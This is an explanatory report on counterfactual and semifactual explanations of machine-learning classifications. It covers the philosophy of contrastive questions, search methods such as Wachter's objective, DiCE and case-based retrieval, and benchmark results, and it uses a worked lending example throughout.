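# Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations of Machine-Learning Classifications

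## What does someone ask when they question a classification?

Counterfactual and semifactual explanations answer questions about a single output of a machine-learning classifier, a model that assigns an input to one of a set of classes. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have put it in a different class, while a semifactual explanation describes a change that would have left it in the same class. For example, if a bank turns down a loan application, the customer might learn that the bank would have approved a smaller loan (a counterfactual), or that it would have refused even if their income had been twice as high (a semifactual).

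Counterfactual and semifactual explanations both belong to explainable AI (XAI), which tries to make the outputs of opaque models understandable to the people who deal with them. XAI researchers have studied counterfactuals far more than semifactuals. Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, cite a survey that reports 350 papers on counterfactuals. When they searched AI, philosophy and psychology for work on semifactuals, they found 62 core papers among 1,150 results.

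### Features, scores and the decision boundary

A classifier works from features, the measurable properties of an input. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophy and psychology know about explanation, illustrates the idea with an imaginary system that sorts pictures of arthropods. Its zoology is deliberately crude:

| Class | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
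|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

A real classifier typically computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score, rather than looking up values in a table like this. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model so that the right class gets the highest score for as many training examples as possible.

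With two classes, one score and a cut-off are enough. Take an imaginary lender that scores applications by the formula

score = 0.04 × income + 0.01 × credit score − 0.05 × loan − 5

with income and loan in thousands of dollars. The lender approves any application that scores 0 or more. An applicant with an income of 40 and a credit score of 500 asks for a loan of 70. The score is 1.6 + 5 − 3.5 − 5 = −1.9, and the lender refuses.

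A decision boundary separates this applicant from those who are approved. It is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to another, which here means every combination of income, credit score and loan that scores exactly 0. In a space with those three quantities as its axes, the boundary is a flat sheet with refusals on one side and approvals on the other. When there are many classes, the boundary between two of them is where their scores tie for highest. An image classifier may have a feature for every pixel, so its boundaries bend through a space of thousands of dimensions, and nobody can draw them or read them off a formula. This is why there is interest in probing them one input at a time. In this report, the query is the input that someone asks about, and a flip is a change in the predicted class caused by changing the query.

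### Fact and foil

Several philosophers have argued that a question like "Why did the lender refuse me?" is incomplete because it doesn't specify the alternative to which the refusal is being compared. Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, traces the argument to Alan Garfinkel, who in 1981 told a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a journalist asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that banks were where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than something else, but not why he robbed rather than earned a living.

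In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) formally defines a why-question by its topic (what happened), its contrast-class (the topic together with the alternatives to it) and a relevance relation, which fixes what sort of reason the asker wants. Eve's offer of an apple may explain why Adam ate the apple rather than the pear, but explaining why he ate it rather than refusing it requires a motive. The relevance relation also matters when someone questions a classifier's decision. An unsuccessful loan applicant may want to know which numbers in the file made the score too low, or why the lender penalises large loans at all. Showing the applicant a changed input can answer only the first question.

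XAI takes the terms "fact" and "foil" from the philosopher Peter Lipton. The fact is what happened, and the foil is what the asker had in mind instead. In "why X rather than Y?", the foil is class Y. The arthropod table shows how much the explanation depends on the foil. If the system labels a picture "fly", someone who expected a beetle needs to know that a fly has five eyes and a beetle has two, because the two animals agree in every other column. Someone who expected a bee needs to know that a fly has no stinger and one fewer pair of wings. The number of eyes doesn't help in this case, because a bee also has five.

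Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that explaining why the fact occurred rather than the foil requires an actual difference between them, a cause of the fact with nothing corresponding to it on the side of the foil. Explaining the fact in full and adding that it rules out the foil is not enough, because whatever explained the fact against one foil would then explain it against all of them. High altitude may explain why Johnson rather than Christie won a race, if only Johnson runs well in thin air, but not why Johnson beat Williams, if Williams runs equally well there. David Lewis proposed citing a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. For example, he went to Monash rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash invited him. But if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test without explaining his choice. Lipton's requirement excludes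 it because the Oxford invitation corresponds to it.

He doesn't say what to cite when there are several differences. This is common in classification (fly and spider differ in four of the five columns), so any method for computing an answer has to decide what to cite, usually by preferring small changes.

Temple argued in 1988 that "rather than" adds nothing, and that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?". Miller reports the reply that a proper answer to Temple's version would have to give all the causes of P and all the causes of not-Q, far more than the asker wanted. Van Bouwel and Weber accept contrastive questions but deny that every why-question is one, since someone who is merely curious may want a complete explanation. That seems right, and it suggests that a counterfactual best serves someone who expected a different result.

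With two classes, the foil is always the other class, so the foil for "refused" is "approved". *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) observes that contrastive and counterfactual explanations are distinct when there are many classes but hard to tell apart in binary tasks. With many classes, someone has to choose the foil. People often leave it unstated, and an explanation that assumes the wrong foil doesn't answer their question. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of Elizabeth, who opened the door "because she was hot". That explains why she didn't leave the door shut, but not why she opened it rather than turn on the air conditioning. Existing methods commonly use the nearest class that would change the decision as the foil. The 2024 paper instead uses a separate model to predict what the person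 was probably thinking, which is closer to what the philosophers meant by a foil.

The applicant might also ask why their application was refused when a neighbour's was approved. Miller calls this a bi-factual question because both outcomes occurred, and in 2021 he knew of no XAI work that addressed it. Lipton suspects that such questions are often about only the applicant's case, and that the neighbour serves as an example of how it might have gone.

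### What users ask

Philosophers mostly worked from invented conversations, whereas Lim and Dey collected questions about context-aware applications, software that reacts to a user's surroundings. They sorted the questions into types that included "why", "why not" and "what if". Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, applied those types to machine learning and matched them against the explanations that existing methods could produce, which led them to add two more. Someone who asks "how to be that" is requesting a counterfactual, a change to the input, usually the smallest possible, that would give it a different prediction. Someone who asks "how to still be this" is requesting a semifactual, a change, usually the largest possible, that would leave the prediction the same. Questions about training data, output, performance and the model's overall logic complete the nine categories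 of their XAI Question Bank.

Liao and colleagues then used the question bank in interviews with 20 designers and user-experience practitioners at IBM. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, of which only 3 belonged to the group made up of "what if", "how to be that" and "how to still be this". The practitioners did not rank that group high, and often ranked "why" and "why not" at the top. These results suggest that users' demand for counterfactuals is not strong.

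The 3 should be read cautiously because the informants were reporting on their users, they all worked for one company, and few commercial products offered such explanations, so users had little occasion to ask for them. Some "why" questions also turn into "what if" questions once they are answered. One informant had tried LIME, a method that lists the features contributing most to a prediction. She complained that it might give "boot cut" as the reason a garment would not sell, without showing whether a skinny cut would have made any difference.

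In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) later built the question bank into a procedure in which designers first collect users' questions and then choose a technique to fit. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) aimed to try the bank on end users directly, and reported no known earlier study that had done so. One of the bank's "how to still be this" questions, as reproduced in *Information That Matters* (2024), asks for the highest or lowest feature one can have and still get the same prediction. The dialogue system in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) answers a similar question with conditions that keep the current prediction unchanged.

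People also ask questions that none of this covers. Of the 170 questions from IBM, 46 fell outside the bank's categories, though 22 of those were too specific to one product to matter much. *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025) showed people driving scenarios with autonomous vehicles and let them ask whatever they liked, with no reward for asking. Few, if any, existing methods answered the specific types of question they asked.

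### The two answers defined

If f is the classifier and x is the query, then f(x) is the class assigned to the query. A counterfactual is a changed input x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x), and a semifactual is a changed input x′ with f(x′) = f(x). If the asker has a particular foil y in mind, the counterfactual must satisfy f(x′) = y, since turning the fly into a bee doesn't help someone who thought it was a beetle. Some writers call the foil itself the counterfactual, which invites confusion because the foil is a class and the counterfactual is an input assigned to that class.

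In the lender example, if the loan drops from 70 to 30 and nothing else changes, the score becomes 1.6 + 5 − 1.5 − 5 = 0.1. The lender approves, so the altered application is a counterfactual. If the loan instead stays at 70 and the income doubles to 80, the score is 3.2 + 5 − 3.5 − 5 = −0.3. The lender still refuses, so the altered application is a semifactual.

These definitions alone are too broad. Every successful applicant in the lender's files is a counterfactual, including a millionaire who has nothing in common with the query, and the rejected applicant with one extra dollar of income is a semifactual. Whether either is useful depends on how far x′ is from the query x. *From Embeddings to Exploration* (Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual search for a counterfactual as a search for an x′ that is close to x but has a different prediction. For semifactuals, Aryal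 and Keane instead prefer an x′ far from the query and near the boundary, because "even if you earned twice as much" is more convincing than "even if you earned a dollar more". They also ask for sparsity, meaning that few features differ between x and x′, and for plausibility, meaning that x′ resembles inputs that actually occur. Both requirements also apply to counterfactuals.

In ordinary English, counterfactuals begin with "if only" and semifactuals with "even if", and philosophers were arguing over the difference long before it was applied to classifiers. In 1947, Nelson Goodman discussed sentences like "even if the match had been struck, it still would not have lit". The if-clause is false and the main clause is true (the match did not light), and people use such a sentence to deny that striking the match would have lit it. In 1982, Jonathan Bennett examined what the words "even" and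 "still" contribute. Aryal and Keane illustrate the debate with the claim that the Americans would still have lost the Vietnam War even with nuclear weapons, meaning that a far greater use of military force would not have changed the outcome. They treat semifactuals as a special case of counterfactuals, but note that philosophers dispute how different the two are and that psychologists have found they affect people's judgements of cause differently.

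Goodman's reading needs some care when the class is based on a score. Doubling the applicant's income to 80 raised the score from −1.9 to −0.3, most of the way to approval. "Even if you earned 80, the lender would still refuse" is therefore true, but it sounds as though income were irrelevant.

### Four ways of changing an input

Simple arithmetic can answer questions about a formula with three features. When nobody can read a classifier's workings, the practical approach is to alter its inputs and observe the outputs. Researchers do this in four main ways. Fuzzing feeds the classifier many randomly altered copies of an input and records which ones it classifies differently. Breaking a feature destroys the information it carries, for instance by shuffling its values among the inputs, while leaving the other features unchanged. Region deletion removes part of an image by covering, greying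 or blurring it. Inpainting fills the removed part with content that fits the rest of the image.

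## How is the answer to "why X rather than Y?" computed?

Many methods that search for a nearby counterfactual build on a formula that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) published in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They were writing about European data-protection law and wanted an explanation that a company could give customers without disclosing how its model works.

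### The search objective

During training, the examples stay fixed and the model changes. Wachter and colleagues do the reverse. They hold the model fixed and adjust the input, looking for the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (s(x′) − t)² + d(x, x′)

Here s(x′) is the model's score for the changed input, and t is the score that input needs to count as a Y. The first term is the squared gap between the two scores, and the second is the distance from the query. The weight λ sets how much the gap matters compared with the distance. If λ is small, the best solution stays near the query and its score is too far from t, so the program solves for x′, raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough.

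The distance is a sum over the features:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation of feature k, measures the feature's typical spread. It is the median distance between the records' values and the feature's median in the data. Dividing a change in the feature by MADₖ puts dollars and credit points on one scale, and a change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much.

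The imaginary lender's applicant (income 40, credit score 500, loan 70) scores −1.9 and needs 0. Each extra thousand of income adds 0.04, so income alone would have to rise by 1.9 / 0.04 = 47.5. The same arithmetic gives the other two single changes that suffice. Their distances depend on how much income, credit score and loan typically vary among applicants:

| Change | Distance with spreads of 20, 50 and 10 | Distance with spreads of 10, 50 and 20 |
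|---|---|---|
| Income from 40 to 87.5 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Credit score from 500 to 690 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Loan from 70 to 32 | 3.8 | 1.9 |

Both columns use the same lender's formula and the same applicant. They differ only in the spread of incomes and loans among other people, which changes the answer from "if you earned more" to "if you borrowed less".

Changing several features at once doesn't shorten the distance here. With the first set of spreads, changing income by one unit of distance raises the model's score by 0.8 points, while changing credit score or loan by the same distance raises it by 0.5, so the closest counterfactual changes only income. This is why a distance that adds up absolute differences (the L1 norm) tends to produce sparse answers. If it added up squared differences instead, the closest counterfactual would change all three features, to an income of 66.7, a credit score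 of 542 and a loan of 61.7.

With λ = 1 the search would end at an income of 71.9, and the lender would still refuse. With λ = 10 it reaches 85.9, and with λ = 100 it reaches 87.3. Increasing λ brings the income closer to the boundary but not quite across it, so a program has to aim slightly past the boundary to change the lender's decision.

Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. They then asked what would have given each student an average prediction, and found that the answer depended greatly on the distance used. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With plain squared distances, the counterfactual had a grade average of 8.4, far off the usual scale, because a one-point change in grade average added no more to the distance than a one-point change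 in exam score. With the MAD-scaled distance, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

The same search treated race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black, as a continuous number and returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When the researchers restricted it to 0 or 1, the counterfactuals for black students included a change of race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. They point out that race may still have mattered even when a counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

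Simple division can't minimize the objective for a neural network, so the usual method is gradient descent. The program calculates how a tiny change to each feature would affect the objective, adjusts the features slightly to lower it, and repeats. This can stop at a local minimum that is not the lowest one, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random inputs and keep the best result.

Gradient descent requires the model's slopes. When only the outputs are available, a program can change one feature at a time in regular steps, holding the others fixed, until the class flips. White and d'Avila Garcez (2020) do this in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*. On the lender, this search would find the three changes in the table, but it misses flips that require two features to change together. White and d'Avila Garcez also argue that flip points alone don't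 make a satisfactory explanation. For instance, an applicant told that a salary of $35,000 rather than $32,000 would have secured a loan doesn't learn that years of employment count only for people who earn less than $34,000. Their system therefore fits a simple equation to the classifier's behaviour around the query and uses the flip points to measure the equation's error.

### Starting from real cases

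Another method skips the optimisation and searches existing records that the classifier puts in a different class from the query, then picks the one most like the query. This record is called the query's nearest unlike neighbour. It is plausible because it is a real case, but it often differs from the query in many features.

Suppose the nearest approved applicant in the lender's files earns 75, has a credit score of 570 and borrowed 65. With spreads of 20, 50 and 10, this person is 3.65 away from the query, compared with 2.4 for raising the income alone. *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them* (Guidotti, 2022) describes several ways to improve on such an answer. One method, NICE, starts from the query and moves it towards the neighbour one feature at a time. Copying only the neighbour's income is not enough for approval, because the model's score is still −0.5. Copying the credit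 score as well raises the model's score to 0.2, so the loan can stay at 70.

Keane and Smyth's case-based method searches for two similar past cases on opposite sides of the boundary, one of which resembles the query and shares its class. It then copies the other case's differing values into the query and checks whether the class flips. If not, it tries another pair. FACE links neighbouring records into a network and searches for the shortest route to the other class through well-populated regions, so every step on the route is a real person's record.

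### Several answers at once

The nearest counterfactual may be no use to the person who asked, since someone who can't earn more may still be able to borrow less. In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) therefore search for k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ together. Their method, DiCE, minimises

(1/k) Σ loss(cᵢ) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

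The first two terms serve the same purpose as in the original objective, but are averaged over the set. The third favors sets whose counterfactuals differ from one another. K is a square table whose entry for counterfactuals i and j is 1 / (1 + the distance between them), and det(K) is its determinant. For two counterfactuals at distance d, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 if they are one unit apart. DiCE averages distances over the features, so the lender's two counterfactuals "income of 87.5" and "loan of 32" are 2.1 apart with the first set of spreads, and their determinant is 0.89. Adding a near-copy of the first one would bring the determinant close to 0.

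DiCE also replaces the squared gap with a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the score is past the boundary by a margin. If the target is the label 1 and the boundary is at 0.5, a squared gap keeps pushing the input further into the other class after it has crossed the boundary, so the explanation gives a larger change than the person needs. After the search, a clean-up step resets slightly changed numerical features to their original values, one by one, as long as the input stays in the target class.

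Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on data about income, credit risk, loans and bail. Even when they requested ten counterfactuals at a time, nearly 100% were distinct and valid, where "valid" means that the classifier put them in the other class. On the bail data, most of the next best method's ten were duplicates or invalid. Greater variety put the counterfactuals farther from the original input, because the members of a varied set cannot all be as close to it as possible.

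This success rate is lower on some data. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports average validity of 96% to 100% for DiCE on three datasets, but as low as 68% on hospital triage records. In *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), only a third of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid.

### Which features may change

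Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, present the main refinements as additions to the original objective. One restricts the search to actionable inputs, which the person could in principle bring about. This rules out, for example, a counterfactual in which an applicant is ten years younger. Others add penalties for each changed feature and for distance from the training data.

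Such limits can change the answer. If the lender's applicant can't earn more than 60, raising the income to that level lifts the score only to −1.1. With the first set of spreads, the closest counterfactual then requires two changes instead of one, and two options tie at a distance of 3.2: an income of 60 with a loan of 48, or an income of 60 with a credit score of 610.

Users can mark a feature as unchangeable, but the software doesn't always enforce this. Guidotti took a 24-year-old applicant from a German credit dataset, whom a neural network had refused a loan, and requested three counterfactuals from each of several methods. Guidotti had marked age as unchangeable, but all three of DiCE's counterfactuals made the applicant 35. A brute-force search found that the network would have approved the loan if the applicant had no telephone or had a co-applicant. The nearest-neighbour method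 lengthened the loan from 20 months to 33. Three methods found no counterfactuals.

A list of the features that a counterfactual may change leaves out how features affect each other. For example, earning a degree takes time, so it also makes a person older. Anyone who intends to act on a counterfactual also needs a model of these causal effects.

### Keeping the result plausible

A counterfactual can combine ordinary values into an absurd record, such as a 19-year-old with 15 years in the same job. To avoid this, many methods first learn what real records look like. Some use a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which one compresses a record into a short code and the other rebuilds the record from the code. The second network has learned to produce realistic records, so a program can search among codes instead of raw inputs. REVISE and TABCF do this by gradient descent.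 CCHVAE samples codes in growing spheres around the query's own code until the classifier assigns one of the rebuilt records a different class, which requires many calls to the classifier but no gradients. PPCEF uses a normalising flow, a model that estimates how densely real data populate each region, to keep the search away from empty regions.

These methods run a new search for every query. Newer methods train a generator once and then use it to produce counterfactuals directly, which researchers call amortised inference. *FlowCF* (Panagiotou and Ntoutsi, 2026) pairs each record in the unwanted class with its ten nearest neighbours in the wanted class and trains a network to predict the displacement from one to the other. A second network acts as a gate for each feature. If the gate is closed, the feature keeps its exact original value, so closing the gates for age or birthplace enforces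 actionability. The trained system is fast because it explains queries without calling the classifier, but this also means it can't detect its failures. In tests, about 6% of its outputs did not flip the class, and one classifier call per output would have caught these failures.

More plausible counterfactuals usually lie farther from the query. *PAR* (2026) reports this tradeoff across methods on three datasets of personal finances. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) reports an extreme case. On one dataset, its new method always flipped the class, while an older method, Glacier, succeeded 36% of the time. The new method's counterfactuals lay more than twice as far from the query as Glacier's, but Glacier's shorter distances are only a weak point in its favor because it usually failed to flip the class.

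### Adversarial examples meet the same objective

Changes too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier put an image in a different class. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example and usually study it as a form of attack. DeepFool, a method for producing adversarial examples, looks for the smallest change that flips the class. Wachter and colleagues call this "a counterfactual by a different name".

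An adversarial example satisfies the objective very well, since the score reaches its target and the distance from the original input is tiny. But a second picture that looks exactly the same does little to explain why a classifier labelled a husky as a wolf. If adversarial examples differ from explanations, the difference must come from a condition that the objective leaves out.

Sparsity is not enough to distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial attacks. Wachter and colleagues observe that most attacks make small changes to many pixels, but they also cite one that alters a single pixel.

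They put more weight on plausibility. Adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they don't come from a "possible world". This is a good reply where plausibility can be measured, but measuring it is hard for photographs. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) describes an indirect check, the oracle score, which tests whether two separately trained classifiers agree that the changed input belongs to the new class. It should catch one model's quirks, though perhaps not those that several models learned from the same data. In tables, a change that exploits a quirk can also produce a plausible input. The German applicant without a telephone is an ordinary person, and the change reverses the refusal.

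A person can at least read that change and name it. Requiring changes to have a visible meaning excludes faint noise and helps the explanation inform somebody. For images, this takes generative models that can redraw part of a picture convincingly. But whether a change meets the requirement depends on the viewer as much as on the classifier, and meeting it doesn't show that the classifier's reason is a good one. The telephone example also meets it, although giving up a telephone hardly makes anyone more creditworthy.

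Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) propose in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* that a counterfactual should be connected to real cases. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path leads from it to a training case that the classifier correctly puts in the same class, without crossing a decision boundary. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region that the classifier assigns to class Y without supporting training data.

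Laugel and colleagues looked for such pockets by drawing a ball around each query that reached as far as the nearest correctly classified case of another class. They scattered points inside it, joined nearby points of the other class into chains, and searched outwards to see whether each chain led to a real case. Depending on the data and the classifier, between 29% and 81% of queries had an unjustified counterfactual nearby. Many pockets were tiny. On a dataset of iris flowers, 41% of queries had one, but on average only 0.05% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On criminal recidivism data, the figures were 81% and 27%. They also ran three existing methods on the queries where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified, and between 63% and 100% of the answers were justified.

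Justification is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds. The lender's boundary is flat and all approvals lie on one side of it, so there are no isolated pockets, and even an application with an impossible credit score of 5,000 counts as justified. Laugel and colleagues also mention, without giving data, that their ongoing experiments suggested that adversarial examples meet the definition. This is plausible, because the region of inputs labelled "wolf" can be connected and still pass very close to every husky.

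None of these conditions fully separates counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Plausibility and visible meaning together exclude the typical adversarial image, and the connection to real cases excludes a different fault. The remaining difference is in what they are useful for. An adversarial example accurately shows how the classifier behaves, which may interest an engineer who wants to know how fragile it is, but it gives the person who asked "why X rather than Y?" nothing to reason with.

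### What comparisons of the methods found

Guidotti tested more than a dozen methods on four datasets, with two kinds of classifier and 100 queries for each combination. Only three of the existing software libraries returned at least 80% of the counterfactuals he requested, and several often returned none. No method did well on every measure, but those that reuse real records or real feature values best balanced closeness, variety and plausibility. Optimisation-based methods were typically ten to a hundred times slower than the rest.

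Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *CEL*, a benchmark of 14 methods on 18 datasets. CADEX, which adapts adversarial examples by adding constraints, produced the counterfactuals closest to the query, but they could lie in regions where real data are scarce. PPCEF and CCHVAE produced plausible counterfactuals that were nearly always valid. DiCE and CEGP changed the fewest features. Computing times ranged from under a second for the original objective to more than 470 seconds for CEGP, which guides the search towards typical members of the target class.

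Panagiotou and Ntoutsi compared FlowCF with six earlier methods, including DiCoFlex, a generator based on a normalising flow. Each method explained 1,000 queries from each of six datasets. These are the averages over the datasets, with the last three columns computed from valid counterfactuals only:

| Method | Valid | Categorical features changed | Numerical features changed | Average numerical change (in standard deviations) |
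|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original objective | 86% | not applicable | 100% | 1.11 |
| DiCE | 100% | 15% | 89% | 0.96 |
| REVISE | 72% | 17% | 99% | 0.82 |
| CCHVAE | 90% | 20% | 100% | 0.76 |
| TABCF | 93% | 46% | 90% | 1.16 |
| DiCoFlex | 100% | 41% | 95% | 0.82 |
| FlowCF | 94% | 39% | 29% | 0.23 |

The L1 distance favours sparse answers at the exact minimum, as in the lending example, where the whole change goes into one feature. Gradient descent only approaches the minimum and tends to leave every other number slightly altered, which is why the first row shows 100% despite the L1 distance. Whether a method looks sparse therefore depends on what the researchers count. DiCE was among the sparsest methods in CEL, and here it changed the fewest categories but almost all of the numbers.

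FlowCF's lead on numerical features is large and holds on all six datasets, but the results come from the method's own designers. The table also shows trade-offs, since DiCE changed far fewer categories and FlowCF's validity dropped to 84% on credit-card default data.

Failed searches can distort such comparisons, because an input that has barely changed scores well on proximity even if its classification stays the same. In the breast-cancer study, DiCE got a slightly better proximity score than the new method (0.917 against 0.900), even though two-thirds of its counterfactuals did not flip the diagnosis. Multiplying proximity by validity, as *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* does, reduces DiCE's score to 0.305. Averaging over valid counterfactuals only, as in the table above, also removes this distortion, but it may favour methods that fail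 on hard queries, since they are then scored only on the easier ones.

All of these methods also assume that the classifier does not change during or after the search. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) deals with models that classify a query using labelled examples supplied with it, without further training. Changing those examples can move the model's decision boundary and so change the nearest counterfactual.

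## How is the answer to "would it still be X?" computed?

A search for a counterfactual can stop once the class flips, but a search for a semifactual has no such stopping point because nearly every input close to the query keeps its class.

### Why a good semifactual is a large change

In the lender's formula, extra income always raises the score. If the lender refuses the applicant from the earlier examples (income 40, credit score 500, loan 70) at an income of 80, it also refuses at every income from 40 to 80, so the semifactual "even if you earned 80" covers every smaller increase. If an income of 87.5 is enough for approval, so is any higher income, and a counterfactual that gives 87.5 covers them all. The most informative semifactual is therefore the largest change that keeps the class, and the most informative counterfactual is the smallest change that flips it. When only one feature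 changes, the two are almost the same. For example, the lender refuses this applicant at an income of 87.4 and approves at 87.5.

This reasoning fails if the classifier doesn't respond in one direction. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2025), in *Even-if Explanations: Formal Foundations, Priorities and Complexity*, mention a classifier that checks whether an even number of features are switched on. Changing one feature flips the class and changing a second restores it, so changing both is a semifactual, but it doesn't show that the class would stay the same if only one changed. They suggest that a semifactual makes sense only if no part of its change would flip the class by itself.

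Distance is not enough either. The lender would also refuse this applicant a loan of 700, a huge change, but nobody expects asking for more to help. Aryal and Keane want semifactuals to be surprising but still convincing. A semifactual can be surprising, for instance, because people expected the change to alter the outcome. In the lender's case, that means moving towards the decision boundary.

The demand for sparsity conflicts with the demand for a large change. Researchers haven't settled on one formal definition that balances the two, according to *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026).

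### Choosing among past cases

The earliest methods came from case-based reasoning, in which a program classifies a query by finding similar past cases. The program can justify its answer by showing the most similar case. In *Explanation oriented retrieval* (2004), Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues argued that a case between the query and the decision boundary is more convincing. Suppose a program recommends discharging a patient with a moderate temperature. A past patient discharged with the same temperature offers some support. One discharged with a much higher temperature offers more, because if that patient was well enough to go home, this one certainly is. Philosophers call this an a fortiori argument.

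Doyle and colleagues scored each neighbouring case by its usefulness as an explanation:

Utility(q, x, c) = Σ_f w_f · ξ(q_f, x_f, c)

Here w_f is the weight of feature f, and ξ is the persuasive value of the difference between the query q and the past case x on that feature, given the class c. The program shows the neighbour with the highest total. Someone has to write ξ by hand for every feature and class, and Aryal and Keane report that the designers had to redefine it halfway through one of their user tests.

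Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, avoided most of this handiwork by using the nearest unlike neighbour, the most similar case in a different class, as a signpost. If n is that neighbour and G is the set of cases in the query's own class, their simplest version, Sim-Miss, picks

argmax over x in G: Sim(x, n)

which is the case in G most similar to n. Global-Sim adds the condition Sim(q, x) > Sim(q, n), so the chosen case must be more similar to the query than n is. Attr-Sim makes that comparison feature by feature and prefers cases that pass it on as many features as possible. As Bridge and Cummins reported in *Knowledge Lite Explanation Oriented Retrieval*, the retrieved cases were often more convincing than those of the hand-coded method.

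Nugent, Doyle and Cunningham (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, fitted a small model to the cases around the query instead. It is a logistic regression, a weighted sum turned into a probability. Among the candidate neighbours C in the query's class, the method picks

argmin over x in C: LR(x)

where LR(x) is the local model's probability that x belongs to that class. The winner is the case that only just belongs.

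Aryal and Keane proposed Most Distant Neighbours (MDN) in 2023 as a simple baseline. For each feature k, it scores the cases in the query's class by

same(q, x) / F + |q_k − x_k| / (largest such difference)

where same(q, x) is the number of features on which the two cases roughly agree and F is the total number of features. It does this separately for cases above and below the query on feature k, then returns the highest scorer over all features.

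These rules can disagree even on a tiny file. Suppose that the nearest approved applicant earns 75, has a credit score of 570 and borrowed 65, as in the earlier example, and that the lender has refused three other people. Distances again use spreads of 20, 50 and 10:

| Refused applicant | Income | Credit score | Loan | Score | Distance from query | Distance from nearest approved case | Chosen by |
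|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 540 | 68 | −0.6 | 2.0 | 1.65 | Global-Sim, Attr-Sim |
| B | 75 | 570 | 76 | −0.1 | 3.75 | 1.1 | Sim-Miss, local model |
| C | 84 | 500 | 70 | −0.14 | 2.2 | 2.35 | MDN |

The local model's choice assumes that the model has recovered the lender's formula. B is the closest to approval but is a poor explanation, because B asked for more than the query's 70 and the lender would have approved B for a loan of 70. Global-Sim excludes B because the approved applicant is only 3.65 from the query. C gives the clearest explanation, "even if you earned 84, the lender would still refuse", but a dataset with twenty features will seldom contain anyone who matches the query on nineteen of them. MDN also searches in both directions, so it could equally return someone who matches the query but asked for 700.

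### Building a new case

Newer methods construct an input instead of looking for one. PIECE, which Kenny and Keane introduced in 2021, finds semifactuals on the way to a counterfactual. *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys* (Aryal and Keane, 2024) describes how PIECE identifies features of the query that would be exceptional in the foil class and changes them, one at a time, to the values expected there. The last version before the class flips is the semifactual. Suppose approved applicants typically earn 80 and have a credit score of 560. Raising a rejected applicant's income to 80 gives a model score of −0.3, still a rejection, and raising the credit score to 560 as well gives 0.3, an approval. PIECE would return the application with only the income raised.

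For images, PIECE works on the features that a neural network extracts from the pixels. Each feature is either inactive (0) or has a positive value, so the model of the foil class has two parts:

p(xᵢ = 0) = 1 − θᵢ, and for xᵢ > 0 the density is θᵢ · fᵢ(xᵢ)

where θᵢ is the probability that feature i is active in that class and fᵢ is the distribution of its values when it is. A feature counts as exceptional if its state (active or inactive) has a probability below a threshold. After altering the exceptional features, the program searches an image generator for a picture whose features match the altered ones as closely as possible.

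C2C-VAE also moves the input q towards the foil class, but in the compressed code of a variational autoencoder. It picks a guide t in that class and decodes the mixture (1 − λ) · code(q) + λ · code(t). The result is a semifactual when λ is small and a counterfactual when λ is large. DSER explains why a system leaves an input unclassified when the prediction is too uncertain. It searches for a distant input that differs from the original in few features and that the system would also leave unclassified.

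Kenny and Huang (2023), in *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes*, turned to people who got the decision they wanted. "Even if you doubled your income, the lender would still refuse" offers a refused applicant nothing to act on, whereas someone with an approved loan may want to know how much more they could borrow. Their method, S-GEN, searches for m actions a₁ to a_m that maximise

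(1/m) Σ P(x, aᵢ) · G(x, aᵢ) + γ · R

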